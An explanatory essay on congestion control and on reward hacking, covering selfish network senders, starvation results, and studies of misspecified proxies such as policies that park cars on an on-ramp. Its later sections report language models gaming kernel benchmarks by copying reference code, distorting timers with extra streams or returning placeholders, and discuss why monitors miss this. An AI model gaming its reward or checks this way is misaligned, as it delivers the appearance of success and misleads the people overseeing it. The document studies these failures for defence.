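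OpenAI still makes part of the decision through its defaults. It began rolling out the model GPT-6.1 Terra in its Work and Codex products on October 26, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Some subscribers' default "Power presets" changed at the same time, and OpenAI told them that they might see Terra at medium effort in place of another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at light effort. A user who keeps to the presets therefore accepts OpenAI's balance of quality, cost and waiting, which OpenAI can change without the user touching a setting.

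## When many controllers share one resource

A subscriber who turns on reasoning for a question uses computing capacity that other people may be waiting for, but she leaves out their wait when she weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. Similarly, when several controllers share a resource and each maximises its own objective, each objective omits the delay caused to the other controllers. An objective that works well for one controller can therefore give all of them a poor result.

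Let N senders share a single-server queue with a capacity of 1. Sender i adds a load of xᵢ, the total load is X, and everyone's mean delay is T = 1/(1 − X). Each sender maximises its own power, throughput divided by delay, which is xᵢ(1 − X). If the others hold their rates steady, a small increase in xᵢ raises this score as long as xᵢ is below 1 − X, so each sender stops when its own load equals the capacity left spare. All N senders face the same condition, which gives

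xᵢ = 1/(N + 1), X = N/(N + 1), T = N + 1.

The senders' scores sum to X(1 − X), which is highest at X = 1/2. If they divided that load equally, each would send 1/(2N), and the wait would be 2 service times for any N.

| Senders | Total load in equilibrium | Mean delay | Each score is lower than at the joint optimum by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 2.8 |
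| 99 | 99% | 100 | 25 |

When nine senders each maximize their own score, each gets 1.8 times the throughput it would have at the joint optimum but waits five times as long. Suppose all nine start at the joint optimum, each using 1/18 of the capacity, and one raises its load to 5/18. The delay rises from 2 to 3.6, that sender's score rises by a factor of 2.8, and the other eight lose 44% of theirs. Once the others also adjust their loads to maximize their own scores, every sender's score falls to about 36% of its starting value.

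In the logarithmic form, a sender that maximises log xᵢ − δ log T stops where 1 − X = δxᵢ, so N such senders settle at a load of N/(N + δ). If they agreed to share the load equally, each would score log(X/N) + δ log(1 − X). The N only adds a constant, so the best load is 1/(1 + δ), the same as for a single sender. The correction is to replace each sender's δ with Nδ, which lowers the selfish load to this level. The factor is N because extra load lengthens the wait for all N senders, while a selfish sender counts only its own wait, or one Nth of the harm.

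The multiplier has to match the number of active senders. Nine senders that each use a weight of 9 instead of 1 will use 50% of the queue's capacity. If six of them stop, the remaining three will use only 25%, and if 81 more join the original nine, together they will use 91%.

A sender that cares only about throughput has a δ of zero, and multiplying δ leaves it at zero. Winstein and Balakrishnan point out that such a sender always gains by transmitting another packet, so the equilibrium is congestion collapse, in which overload leaves the network delivering little useful data. They also cite a 2002 study by Akella and others in which every sender had to run the same kind of TCP and could choose only how fast to speed up and how sharply to slow down. Even with these restrictions, the equilibrium was inefficient except when senders ran Reno, an early version of TCP, through a simple first-come,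 first-served buffer. Those senders used the link efficiently but divided it unfairly.

### One algorithm for everyone

Remy, the program that computes congestion-control rules by simulation, avoids the selfish equilibrium because it tests each candidate rule with every sender using it. In the example, when all senders share the same rate x, each one's objective is log x + δ log(1 − Nx). Raising x adds N times as much load as one sender would add alone, so delay counts N times as heavily in the search, and nobody has to calculate the multiplier.

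Winstein and Balakrishnan call this approach superrationality, a term they take from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In ordinary game theory, a player takes the other players' behaviour as given and chooses the best reply. A superrational player still pursues its own interest, but assumes the others reason as it does and will arrive at the same algorithm. It therefore looks for the algorithm that serves it best if everyone runs it.

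This assumption is sound for a company that installs the software on every machine in its datacentre, but nothing makes other senders on the Internet follow it. The sender that moved from 1/18 to 5/18 is an example of how much a single defector can gain. A sender can also have the same effect unintentionally, by running older software that ignores delay.

Winstein and Balakrishnan tested one of Remy's controllers against such software on a simulated link of 15 megabits per second. They had designed the controller for round trips of up to 10 seconds, so that a competitor that filled the buffer would not push it outside its design range. Against Compound, the result depended on how long the senders paused between transfers. With pauses averaging 200 milliseconds, Remy's controller got 2.1 megabits per second and Compound got 1.8, because Remy's controller took up free capacity more quickly.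 With pauses of 10 milliseconds, there was little free capacity, and Compound got 3.9 megabits per second while Remy's controller got 2.3. Winstein and Balakrishnan describe the same pattern for CUBIC, but in both CUBIC tests they report, with pauses averaging half a second, Remy's controller was well ahead.

### The price of preparing for TCP

In 2014, Sivaraman and colleagues measured what a controller gains and loses if its designers expect competition from TCP. They used Remy to design two controllers for a link of about 10 megabits per second with two senders. The "TCP-naive" controller competed only with copies of itself during design. In half of its design runs, the "TCP-aware" controller competed with a simulated sender that behaved much like NewReno, a version of TCP that halves its window after a loss.

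When each controller shared the link only with copies of itself, the two had about the same throughput, but the naive one had 55% less queueing delay. When they competed with NewReno, the naive controller got less than its fair share of the link, while the aware one got its full share, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the naive one. NewReno's queueing delay was also lower when it competed with the aware controller.

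In recordings of the queue, the aware controller kept longer queues than the naive one when TCP was absent and shorter queues when TCP was present. The recordings therefore don't support describing it as simply the more aggressive of the two. Its rules respond differently to different competitors, but imperfectly, since it still more than doubles the queueing delay among its own kind.

The experiment is small (two senders, one link, and a competitor much like the one in the design runs), so the percentages would change on other networks. The dilemma would remain, because a new algorithm has to share the Internet with old ones for years. Preparing it to compete with TCP means accepting longer delays even after the last TCP sender has gone, but without that preparation it will be hard to persuade anyone to switch first. Sivaraman and colleagues think this helps explain why Vegas and other algorithms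 that respond to delay were slow to spread.

### Senders who value delay differently

Senders that all use new software can also compete if their objectives differ. Suppose two senders share the single-server queue, one with δ = 0.1 and the other with δ = 10. If each maximises its own score, the first sends at 90% of capacity, the second sends at 0.9%, and the mean delay is 11. Alone on the line, the second would have sent at 9% with a delay of 1.1.

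Sivaraman and colleagues suspected that no design could satisfy both kinds of sender on one link, since packets in the same queue wait equally long. They used Remy to design controllers for the two weights, first separately and then together, and ran one of each on a simulated 10 Mbps link. Much as the example suggests, when the controllers were designed separately, the delay-sensitive sender had far higher delays than when it ran alone.

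The jointly designed pair did better than the researchers had expected. The delay-sensitive sender had shorter delay and higher throughput than in the separately designed pair, and the two senders had different average delays even though they shared a queue. This was possible because the senders paused at random, for an average of one second, so each was sometimes active alone.

Along with the improvement, the throughput-sensitive sender lost throughput when it shared the link with delay-sensitive senders. It also lost throughput when it ran only with its own kind, because it left capacity for delay-sensitive senders that might join. The delay-sensitive sender lost little in either case.

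Remy maximises the sum of the senders' scores, which favours the sender with the larger delay weight. In the two-sender queue, the sum is highest when each sends at 8% of capacity with a delay of 1.2, so the throughput-sensitive sender would have to cut its rate by more than nine-tenths. One sender's δ therefore also affects how much the other must give up. This is reasonable if both weights accurately reflect need, but a sender that could set its own δ would have a reason to exaggerate it.

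### Jaffe's theorem

In joint design, the designer works out the right behaviour in advance from a model of the network and its users. Senders might instead try to find the joint optimum while they run, each using its own measurements. Jaffe (1981) formally described a class of "decentralized flow control algorithms" and proved that none of these algorithms can maximise the whole network's power if links behave like M/M/1 queues. He also proved that the same holds for any objective based only on the users' throughputs and average delay, and that a narrower class of algorithms cannot even come close to maximum power.

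The reason is that the computers at the ends of a connection can't tell different networks apart, according to *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion Control*, a reading list from ICIR, an Internet research centre in Berkeley. Suppose a sender using a single-server queue has a rate of 0.1 and measures a mean delay of 2. It may be alone on a line with a capacity of 0.6, in which case it should triple its rate to maximise power. Or it may be one of five equal senders on a line with a capacity of 1, where the total load of 0.5 already maximises power.

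Experimenting with its rate will not help the sender decide, because while the others hold steady, its delay at any rate x is 1/(0.6 − x) in both cases. It can learn how much capacity the others leave, which is all it needs to maximise its own power, but the joint optimum also depends on how much they use.

The theorem rules out senders reaching the best total by adjusting their rates based only on their own throughput and average delay. It doesn't prove that software at the ends of a network can never find a good joint outcome, because a real sender can measure more than those two quantities. For example, it can estimate a line's capacity by sending two packets back to back and measuring how far apart they arrive. *New Flow Control Power is Decentralizable and Fair* (Selga, 1984) claimed both properties for a new version of power.

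### Prices set by the links

Objectives that contain only throughput are much easier to decentralise. In a scheme that the mathematician Frank Kelly and colleagues published in 1998, each link has a price, and each sender chooses its rate by comparing the value of more throughput with the prices along its path. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, describe an algorithm of this kind, in which senders maximise their utility minus the cost of bandwidth while links adjust their prices. A link can use the same sort of update that enforces a limit on delay, with its load in place of the delay:

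p ← max(0, p + η(load − capacity)).

If a sender's utility from throughput x is log x, its marginal utility is 1/x, so it sends at x = 1/p, where p is the total price of its path.

In the earlier example of two 10-megabit-per-second lines in series, with one long connection across both and a short connection on each, the price settles at 0.15 per line. Each short connection sends at 1/0.15 = 6.7 megabits per second. The long one faces both prices, so it sends at 1/0.30 = 3.3 megabits per second. These are the proportionally fair shares, reached without any controller having information about the number of connections or the others' objectives. Low and Lapsley's algorithm also allows for feedback delays that vary over time.

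Ordinary TCP already works much like this. It roughly maximises the sum of −1/x across senders, where x is each sender's rate. A sender with that utility sets its marginal utility, 1/x², equal to the price p, so it sends at x = 1/√p. Reno's average rate is proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so the loss rate acts as the price.

The key assumption is that each user's score depends only on that user's own throughput. Users then affect one another only through the capacity limits, and each link's load and limit can be measured at that link. When the score includes delay, each sender's load also directly changes every other sender's score. A link could still set a price that accounts for this effect. In the N-sender queue, the right price is p = Nδ/(1 − X), and a sender that maximises log x − px will then send at the joint optimum. But setting this price requires Nδ, the total of the users' delay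 weights, which can't be measured from the queue.

If the objective leaves out delay and counts only throughput, the optimum loads every busy line to 100%, where an M/M/1 queue grows without limit. An operator can avoid this by having the link calculate its price as if its capacity were 9 megabits per second instead of 10. The load then settles at 90%, and the mean delay on the example line is 12 milliseconds. This replaces the users' different delay weights with one limit for everybody, which is less precise but needs only information the link already has.

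### Full buffers

If the objective penalizes only lost packets, a sender incurs no penalty for delay until the buffer overflows. Senders that react only to loss therefore fill the buffer, whatever its size, causing delay known as bufferbloat.

On a line of 10 megabits per second with 50 milliseconds of travel time and a 2.5-megabyte buffer, about 60 kilobytes in transit are enough to keep the line busy. A NewReno sender still enlarges its window until the buffer overflows, and by then packets wait two seconds. It then halves its window, but 1.2 megabytes remain in the queue, so the delay never drops much below one second. A buffer one-fortieth the size would have carried the same traffic.

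Other senders in the same first-come queue can't remove the delay by slowing down, because the NewReno sender takes the space they free up, as CUBIC did with Astraea.

Link designers made delays worse while pursuing a reasonable goal. Winstein and Balakrishnan explain that designers of new kinds of link are judged by how fast TCP runs over them. Because TCP slows down after any loss, some of these designers worked hard to hide losses, which often just added intolerably long delays. TCP's rules kept the line full, and neither TCP's designers nor the link designers included delay in their measure of success.

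### Starvation

Newer algorithms such as BBR, Vivace and Copa try to keep delay bounded without waiting for packet loss. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022) that such algorithms can leave one of two connections with almost no throughput, even when both run the same algorithm.

The trouble comes from jitter, which is variation in delay that the queue doesn't cause. An operating system may take a few milliseconds to process a packet, and a Wi-Fi device may delay acknowledgements by tens of milliseconds to send them in a batch. Vegas is designed to keep a fixed number of its packets in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes add 0.5 milliseconds of delay at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 at 960. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in estimating that delay can therefore make a sender's rate wrong by a factor of ten.

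The theorem covers every algorithm that uses at least some fixed share of a link's capacity and, on a steady link, settles into a small range of delays. The argument goes like this:

1. The algorithm must work at any link speed, but its delays have to stay within a bound. There are endlessly many speeds and only so much room for the delays, so two very different speeds, say 1 and 1,000 megabits per second, must lead to nearly the same delay.
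2. Put two senders on one link of 1,001 megabits per second. Let jitter make up the small differences, so that one sender measures exactly the delays it would see alone on the slow link, and the other those it would see alone on the fast link.
3. Each sender then behaves as it would on its own link, so one sends a thousand times as much as the other. The link is full, and neither sender ever measures anything that would make it change its rate.

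This can happen if the jitter is more than twice the range over which the algorithm's own delay varies. The ratio has no upper limit because the two speeds in the first step can differ by any amount.

A worst-case proof doesn't show that starvation is common, so Arun and colleagues also tested real algorithms by running pairs of connections over an emulated 120-megabit-per-second link. Allegro, in the last row, is an older algorithm related to Vivace, and it responds to loss.

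| Algorithm | Difference between the two connections | Slower connection | Faster connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet's round trip took 59 ms instead of 60 on one connection | 8.8 Mbps | 95 Mbps |
| BBR | Travel times of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 Mbps | 107 Mbps |
| Vivace | Acknowledgements arrived only every 60 ms on one connection | 9.9 Mbps | 99.4 Mbps |
| Allegro | One connection lost 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 Mbps | 99.1 Mbps |

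The BBR result is the most worrying for ordinary users, because two downloads in one house often come from servers at different distances. The Vivace test used a harsher condition, 60-millisecond batches, which the researchers needed because the emulator added its own jitter to both connections. In the Allegro test, starvation occurred only when the two connections had different loss rates. One connection with 2% loss could fill the link by itself, and two with 2% loss each shared it fairly.

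No choice of δ would prevent this. The two senders have the same objective and the same rules, so they satisfy the assumption behind superrational design, but they receive different measurements. Adding a fairness term would not help unless a sender could detect that it was taking the other's share.

Reno and CUBIC did better in the jitter tests. When one connection's receiver acknowledged packets in groups of up to four, the other connection got 2.7 times as much throughput with Reno and 3.2 times as much with CUBIC, which is unfair but well short of starvation. These algorithms regularly fill the buffer and then back off. The resulting large swings in delay make them bad for phone calls but also protect the slower connection, which can catch up each time the faster one backs off. They lose this protection when one connection loses packets for reasons other than congestion.

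### Replies to the starvation result

Arun and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to let delay vary by at least half the expected jitter. Another is to support only a limited range of link speeds and use the available delays more efficiently. If queueing delay can reach about 100 milliseconds, jitter is at most 10 milliseconds, and one sender may get up to twice the rate of another, Vegas's formula for converting delay into a rate works over only about a fivefold range of rates. A formula that halves the rate with every additional 10 milliseconds of delay covers roughly a thousandfold range. They checked a simple algorithm based on this formula with an automated tool and found no failures in short runs, but did not prove that it always works.

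Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, stresses that the proof does not rule out an algorithm that bounds delay without settling into a small range. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) present one in *FRCC*. They start from the same difficulty as Jaffe's theorem. A sender getting 1 megabit per second on a 4-megabit link can't determine whether three other senders are using the rest or only one is. Its fair share is 1 megabit per second in the first case and 2 in the second.

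Existing algorithms get round this with an unstated convention that translates a measurement into a fair rate, such as Reno's square root of the loss rate. Since rates range over many orders of magnitude and delays do not, a small error in the measurement can become an enormous error in the rate. FRCC's senders use the queueing delay to agree on a fraction of the link instead:

target fraction = min(1, D/queueing delay),

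where D is the amount of jitter that the algorithm should tolerate. With D = 10 milliseconds, a queueing delay of 40 means that each sender should have a quarter of the link. A fraction can't exceed 1, so errors stay limited at any link speed.

To find out whether it has more or less than its quarter, a sender briefly enlarges its window by an amount proportional to its throughput divided by the target fraction, and measures how much the delay grows. If it has more than a quarter, the delay grows by more than expected, and the sender slows down. These probes must be large enough to stand out from the jitter, and they create the swings in delay that the 2022 theorem requires. In tests, FRCC shared links fairly among three connections in conditions where BBR, Copa and CUBIC did not.

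FRCC's fairness adds delay. Agarwal and colleagues give a queueing delay of about 40 milliseconds for four senders and 10 milliseconds of jitter. This delay grows in proportion to the number of senders, so nine would bring it to about 90 milliseconds, a large part of the 150 that a good video call allows. FRCC also doesn't address competition with other algorithms, small buffers, packet loss or short transfers. It shows that bounded unfairness and bounded delay are compatible, but it isn't ready to replace CUBIC.

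FRCC's estimate of the target fraction is also an estimate of N, which a sender in the logarithmic example needs to correct its delay weight. FRCC has no delay weight, so it does not use the estimate this way. In *Contracts*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) argue more generally that the choice of convention determines how robust, fair and congested the network will be and what range of speeds it supports, so improving one of these worsens another.

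### Where each remedy fits

Joint design needs no new equipment, and it can take different users' delay weights into account. It suits a network with one owner, who can install the same software everywhere and keep the model of the traffic up to date. A datacentre comes close to this. On the public Internet, the designer would have to include every important competitor in the simulations, and would still have no solution for jitter that makes identical senders behave differently.

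Prices also work best under one owner or where users pay real bills. On the Internet, the "price" is only a signal, and a sender that ignores it gets more throughput without penalty. Within a company, a central program can assign rates directly. Arun mentions two such systems, SWAN and BwE, as alternatives to letting senders divide the capacity themselves.

Active queue management deals with bufferbloat without any change to the senders, as Comcast's comparison of home gateways showed. It does less for fairness, because aggressive and less aggressive senders may respond very differently to the same signal. Marking packets has an advantage over dropping them, because jitter and faulty wireless links do not produce marks. Arun and colleagues conjecture that marks, together with algorithms that ignore small losses, could prevent starvation, but this remains unproven.

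Separate queues change each sender's incentive. Suppose a router makes any packets that a sender adds beyond the others' rate wait behind everyone else's. That sender then bears all the extra delay it causes, instead of the ninth it would bear if nine senders shared one queue. If each of the nine maximises its own power, they will settle at a load of 50% without knowing how many senders there are. Fair queueing, in which a router keeps one queue per connection and serves them in turn, approximates this rule. The starvation theorem does not cover fair queueing, because it applies only to algorithms that run at the ends of a connection without such help from the router.

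The usual objection is that routers are hard to change. Agarwal and colleagues note that when a scheme writes information into packets, older routers may drop those packets, and the scheme may conflict with encryption. Keeping a queue for every connection also takes memory and processing in a fast router. Yu, Sonchack and Liu (2022) propose a simpler mechanism, Cebinae, which gradually moves senders' shares of a link towards max-min fairness, whatever algorithms they run.

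The objection is weaker for a home connection, where the upload and the video call pass through a single modem. The modem handles few connections at once, and the Internet provider often supplies it and can update it. Separate queues with active queue management are the best remedy there, because they protect the call from software that nobody in the house chose. But they divide the line's capacity by connection, so an application that opens ten connections gets ten shares unless the modem groups them by device or user.

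## What stronger optimisation does to a faulty objective

Training can produce tricks like opening ten connections to get ten shares of a line, which a programmer would have to think of, because it keeps whatever behaviour raises the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the stated formula (the proxy reward) but badly on what its designers want (the true reward).

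Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether stronger optimisation makes the problem worse. They trained policies on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game, then scored them on a true reward not used in training.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fault. A proxy can give the right quantities the wrong weights, replace a quantity with a different one, or measure the right quantity on only part of the system.

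A mistaken δ gives the objective the wrong weights. If an operator wants δ = 1 but enters 0.1, the single-server queue runs at 91% utilisation with a mean delay of 11 service times, instead of 50% and 2. That result is bad but limited, because a better optimiser moves the delay closer to 11 service times but not beyond.

One autoscaling reward used utilisation in place of cost. This measures the wrong thing, and the damage can be much larger. Suppose a service receives 400 requests per second, and a cache, which stores ready answers, handles 300 of them immediately. The other 100 go to a server whose mean delay must not exceed 50 milliseconds. In the single-server queue, meeting that limit requires spare capacity of 20 requests per second at any load. The controller's objective is to maximise utilisation within the limit.

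| What the controller can change | Load on the server | Capacity rented | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Capacity | 100 | 120 | 83% |
| Capacity and the cache | 400 | 420 | 95% |

Utilisation rises each time the controller is given a new power, but cost first falls and then more than triples. Switching off the cache creates needless work, which raises utilisation because the same 20 spare units become a smaller share of a larger total. An engineer who tested only the middle controller would have concluded that utilisation was an excellent substitute for cost.

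An objective that measures delay only in the modem is too narrow, because it misses the time packets wait on the computer. On the 10-megabit line, a sender that holds ten packets on the computer instead of in the modem cuts the measured delay by 12 milliseconds, but the user's total delay stays the same.

### Cars that never merge

The best-known experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* takes place on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. The learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, using the position and speed of each one and of the cars just ahead of and behind it.

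The true reward penalises average commute time and acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of the cars, which sounds like the same goal.

Small policies merged the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so the cars already on the highway no longer had to make room. Average speed rose because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

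Average speed can rise while average commute time gets worse. In an invented example, 18 cars on the highway and 2 from the ramp all drive at 20 metres per second, so each covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. If the 2 stop and the 18 speed up to 24, average speed rises to 21.6. The 18 now need about 42 seconds, but once the other 2 have waited ten minutes, the average time is 97.5 seconds. This happens because a stopped car can lower average speed only by its own share, but it adds to average commute time for as long as it waits.

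Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the policies by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger policies generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The results for all nine proxies were:

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall in larger policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
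| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
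| Video game | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes |

True reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies and with three of the four that used a wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern fits the queue example, where a wrong δ did limited damage.

Besides policy size, the researchers varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of the policy's information. In the video game whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first raised both proxy and true reward, then lowered true reward, although larger policies had not lowered it there. In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. With finer steps, true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so someone monitoring only the proxy would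 have missed the decline. In the simulated epidemic, more frequent testing gave the policy better information, but true reward fell slightly and the proxy again changed little.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the clearest measure of the damage on the merging road. A policy that imitated human driving had a true reward of −2,280. A policy trained on average speed got −57,380, about 25 times worse, and one trained on the true reward got −930.

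The "true" objective in these studies is whichever one the researchers chose. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treat the patient's expected costs as the true goal and health risk as the faulty proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues treat health as the true goal and use a proxy that prioritises saving money, so opposite policies would count as failures in the two papers. The on-ramp is a better example because hardly anyone would defend leaving cars parked there.

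### Why a weak optimiser can look well behaved

The proxy on the merging road was the same for small and large policies, and only the large ones parked the cars. This can happen as follows:

1. The designer picks a proxy by thinking of ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.
2. A weak optimiser can reach only a limited range of policies. If these all resemble ordinary driving, the one with the best proxy score also has a good true score, and training improves both.
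3. A larger network, longer training or finer control adds policies to that range. Some of them, such as holding a car still for the whole run, break the link between speed and commute time.
4. Training favours the higher proxy score, however small the lead. In the example above, parking the cars raises average speed by only 8%, but that is enough for training to switch to it, and true reward then drops all at once.

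Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two are strongly correlated. Over 30 runs of each policy, Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between proxy and true reward in most cases, including some where true reward had fallen. The correlation was negative only on the merging road with average speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation on that road because they measured it in situations that arise under human-like driving. A designer who checked the proxy against recordings of normal traffic would therefore be reassured by a correlation that no longer held after training.

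A model may also be capable of an exploit but rarely produce it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which a small language model never exploited a known bias in its reward. It suggests that the behaviour was so rare that training would have needed many more steps to find it. Where exploitation did occur, it began at widely varying times, so a run without exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it.

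Greater capability can also make exploits less attractive. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, because it could rarely write a correct kernel and copies were almost the only answers that earned a reward. The team switched to a larger model to fix this, but that model too learned to rewrite the easy operations and leave the computationally demanding ones unchanged. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the explanation by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each training step. The models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

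These findings are compatible with the traffic results. On the merging road, even a small policy could merge properly, and more capacity added only the exploit. In kernel writing, the exploit was easy and the proper solution hard, so more capacity helped. The effect of more capacity depends on whether the exploit or the proper solution takes less capacity to find, and a designer seldom knows that in advance.

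### Detecting a faulty policy

If true reward can drop without warning, an operator wants to catch a bad policy before using it. In a test set up by Pan and colleagues, a detector gets one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must identify the problematic policies in an unknown set without seeing their true reward.

The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare the actions it might take with those the trusted policy might take in the same situation. A detector's score is either the average or the range of these differences over the run. The table shows how often a detector scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

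| Task | Problematic policies | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Lane bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

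Every detector performs close to chance on at least one task, and nobody could know beforehand which detector to trust. Some of the better-looking results are also weak. On the first task, all three detectors reach a best F-1 score of 0.824 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms), but flagging all ten policies as problematic would give the same score.

A deeper problem with the approach is that distance from a trusted policy measures novelty, not harm. A policy that found a better way to merge would also be far from the trusted one. Later work on language models still uses the idea. For example, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) treats cheating in code as an outlier among several attempts at the same task. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes simple anomaly detection as insufficient for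 such models.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no deterministic monitor can reliably tell from the training record alone whether every rewarded answer is correct. The proof compares two cases with identical prompts, answers and rewards, where every rewarded answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training proceeds identically in both, so the monitor must give the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. On the merging road, somebody therefore has to measure commute times, at least occasionally.

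### Staying close to a trusted policy

Since parked cars are almost unknown in ordinary driving, Laidlaw and colleagues propose to penalise a policy for entering situations that a trusted policy rarely enters. The controller maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ²,

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the two policies differ in how often each combination of situation and action occurs. Say a policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 0.1%. Its χ² is then about 9.8. The KL divergence, the measure that developers usually use to keep a language model close to its earlier version, would be only about 0.37, so χ² is far harsher on rare behaviour.

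The method is backed by a theorem. If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the trusted policy, a large enough gain in the proxy, relative to χ², guarantees that the true reward has also risen. Training may not be able to find such a gain, however, and r is unknown in practice because the true reward is unavailable.

Medians over five training runs, with the best λ for each method, were as follows:

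| | Merging road | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

On the merging road, training without the penalty ended in disaster. Adding the penalty produced better results than human-like driving and achieved 84% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the epidemic it achieved only about 11%. The penalty limits performance when good results require behaviour that the trusted policy never shows, because it rules out that behaviour along with the exploits. Both figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because choosing the best λ required the true reward.

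The choice of distance matters a lot. One variant for the merging road used KL divergence to compare only the situations. Its median was a respectable −1,340, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22,600, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

### Preparing for the worst, or repairing the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption about correlation but train against the least favourable true reward that satisfies it. With P for the average proxy score, on a scale where the trusted policy has mean 0 and variance 1, the objective becomes

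rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy at r = 0.9 and about three times its weight at r = 0.3, the value they used for traffic. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. On the merging road, their average scores were also higher and steadier over a wide range of possible true rewards.

The operator gives up performance in the likely cases to guard against rewards that perhaps nobody holds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of excessive caution. They offer a less cautious version that considers only weighted sums of known quantities, but it loses some of its advantage when the true reward contains a quantity missing from the list, as commute time was in their traffic test. There is also no principled way to choose the correlation r, so the method replaces uncertainty about a weight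 with uncertainty about r.

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train a policy on the proxy, then show an evaluator pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy from the answers, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour the evaluator rejected. They then repeat the process.

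The repaired proxies led to better policies than the reference in every simulation. On the merging road, however, the method was not statistically significantly better than the strongest alternatives, and early on it only matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. The method also takes the evaluator's time and relies on them to notice the cars on the ramp. The experiments did not test whether a person would notice those cars, because a program generated the answers from the true reward.

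Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether a repaired proxy, which covers the exploits that training has already found, holds up under stronger optimisation. Further training gave the same or better results in the traffic and epidemic simulations, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation.

### What testing can catch

Much of the evidence supports the view that this is ordinary tuning, in which test results look wrong and engineers replace a poor formula with a better one. Four of the nine faulty proxies did no harm as policies grew. A single plot of commute times would have exposed the parked cars, and measuring round-trip times in the datacentre would have exposed Remy's long delays.

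Recent work on fast kernels, which uses real chips, also supports this. The objective there is running time, a form of delay. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels and found that some programs distorted the timing by creating additional streams, which are separate queues of work on the chip. The benchmark reported an 18-fold speedup, though the computation was no faster. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes programs that returned a placeholder and did the arithmetic only when the benchmark checked the answer, after the timed part. Both are faults in the objective's scope. The benchmark's creators found and blocked these tricks, for example by disabling additional streams.

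*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of trick, including kernels that ran but had their output discarded. Li and colleagues warn that detecting such behaviour often takes careful human inspection. Testing caught these faults because specialists doubted the timing measurements.

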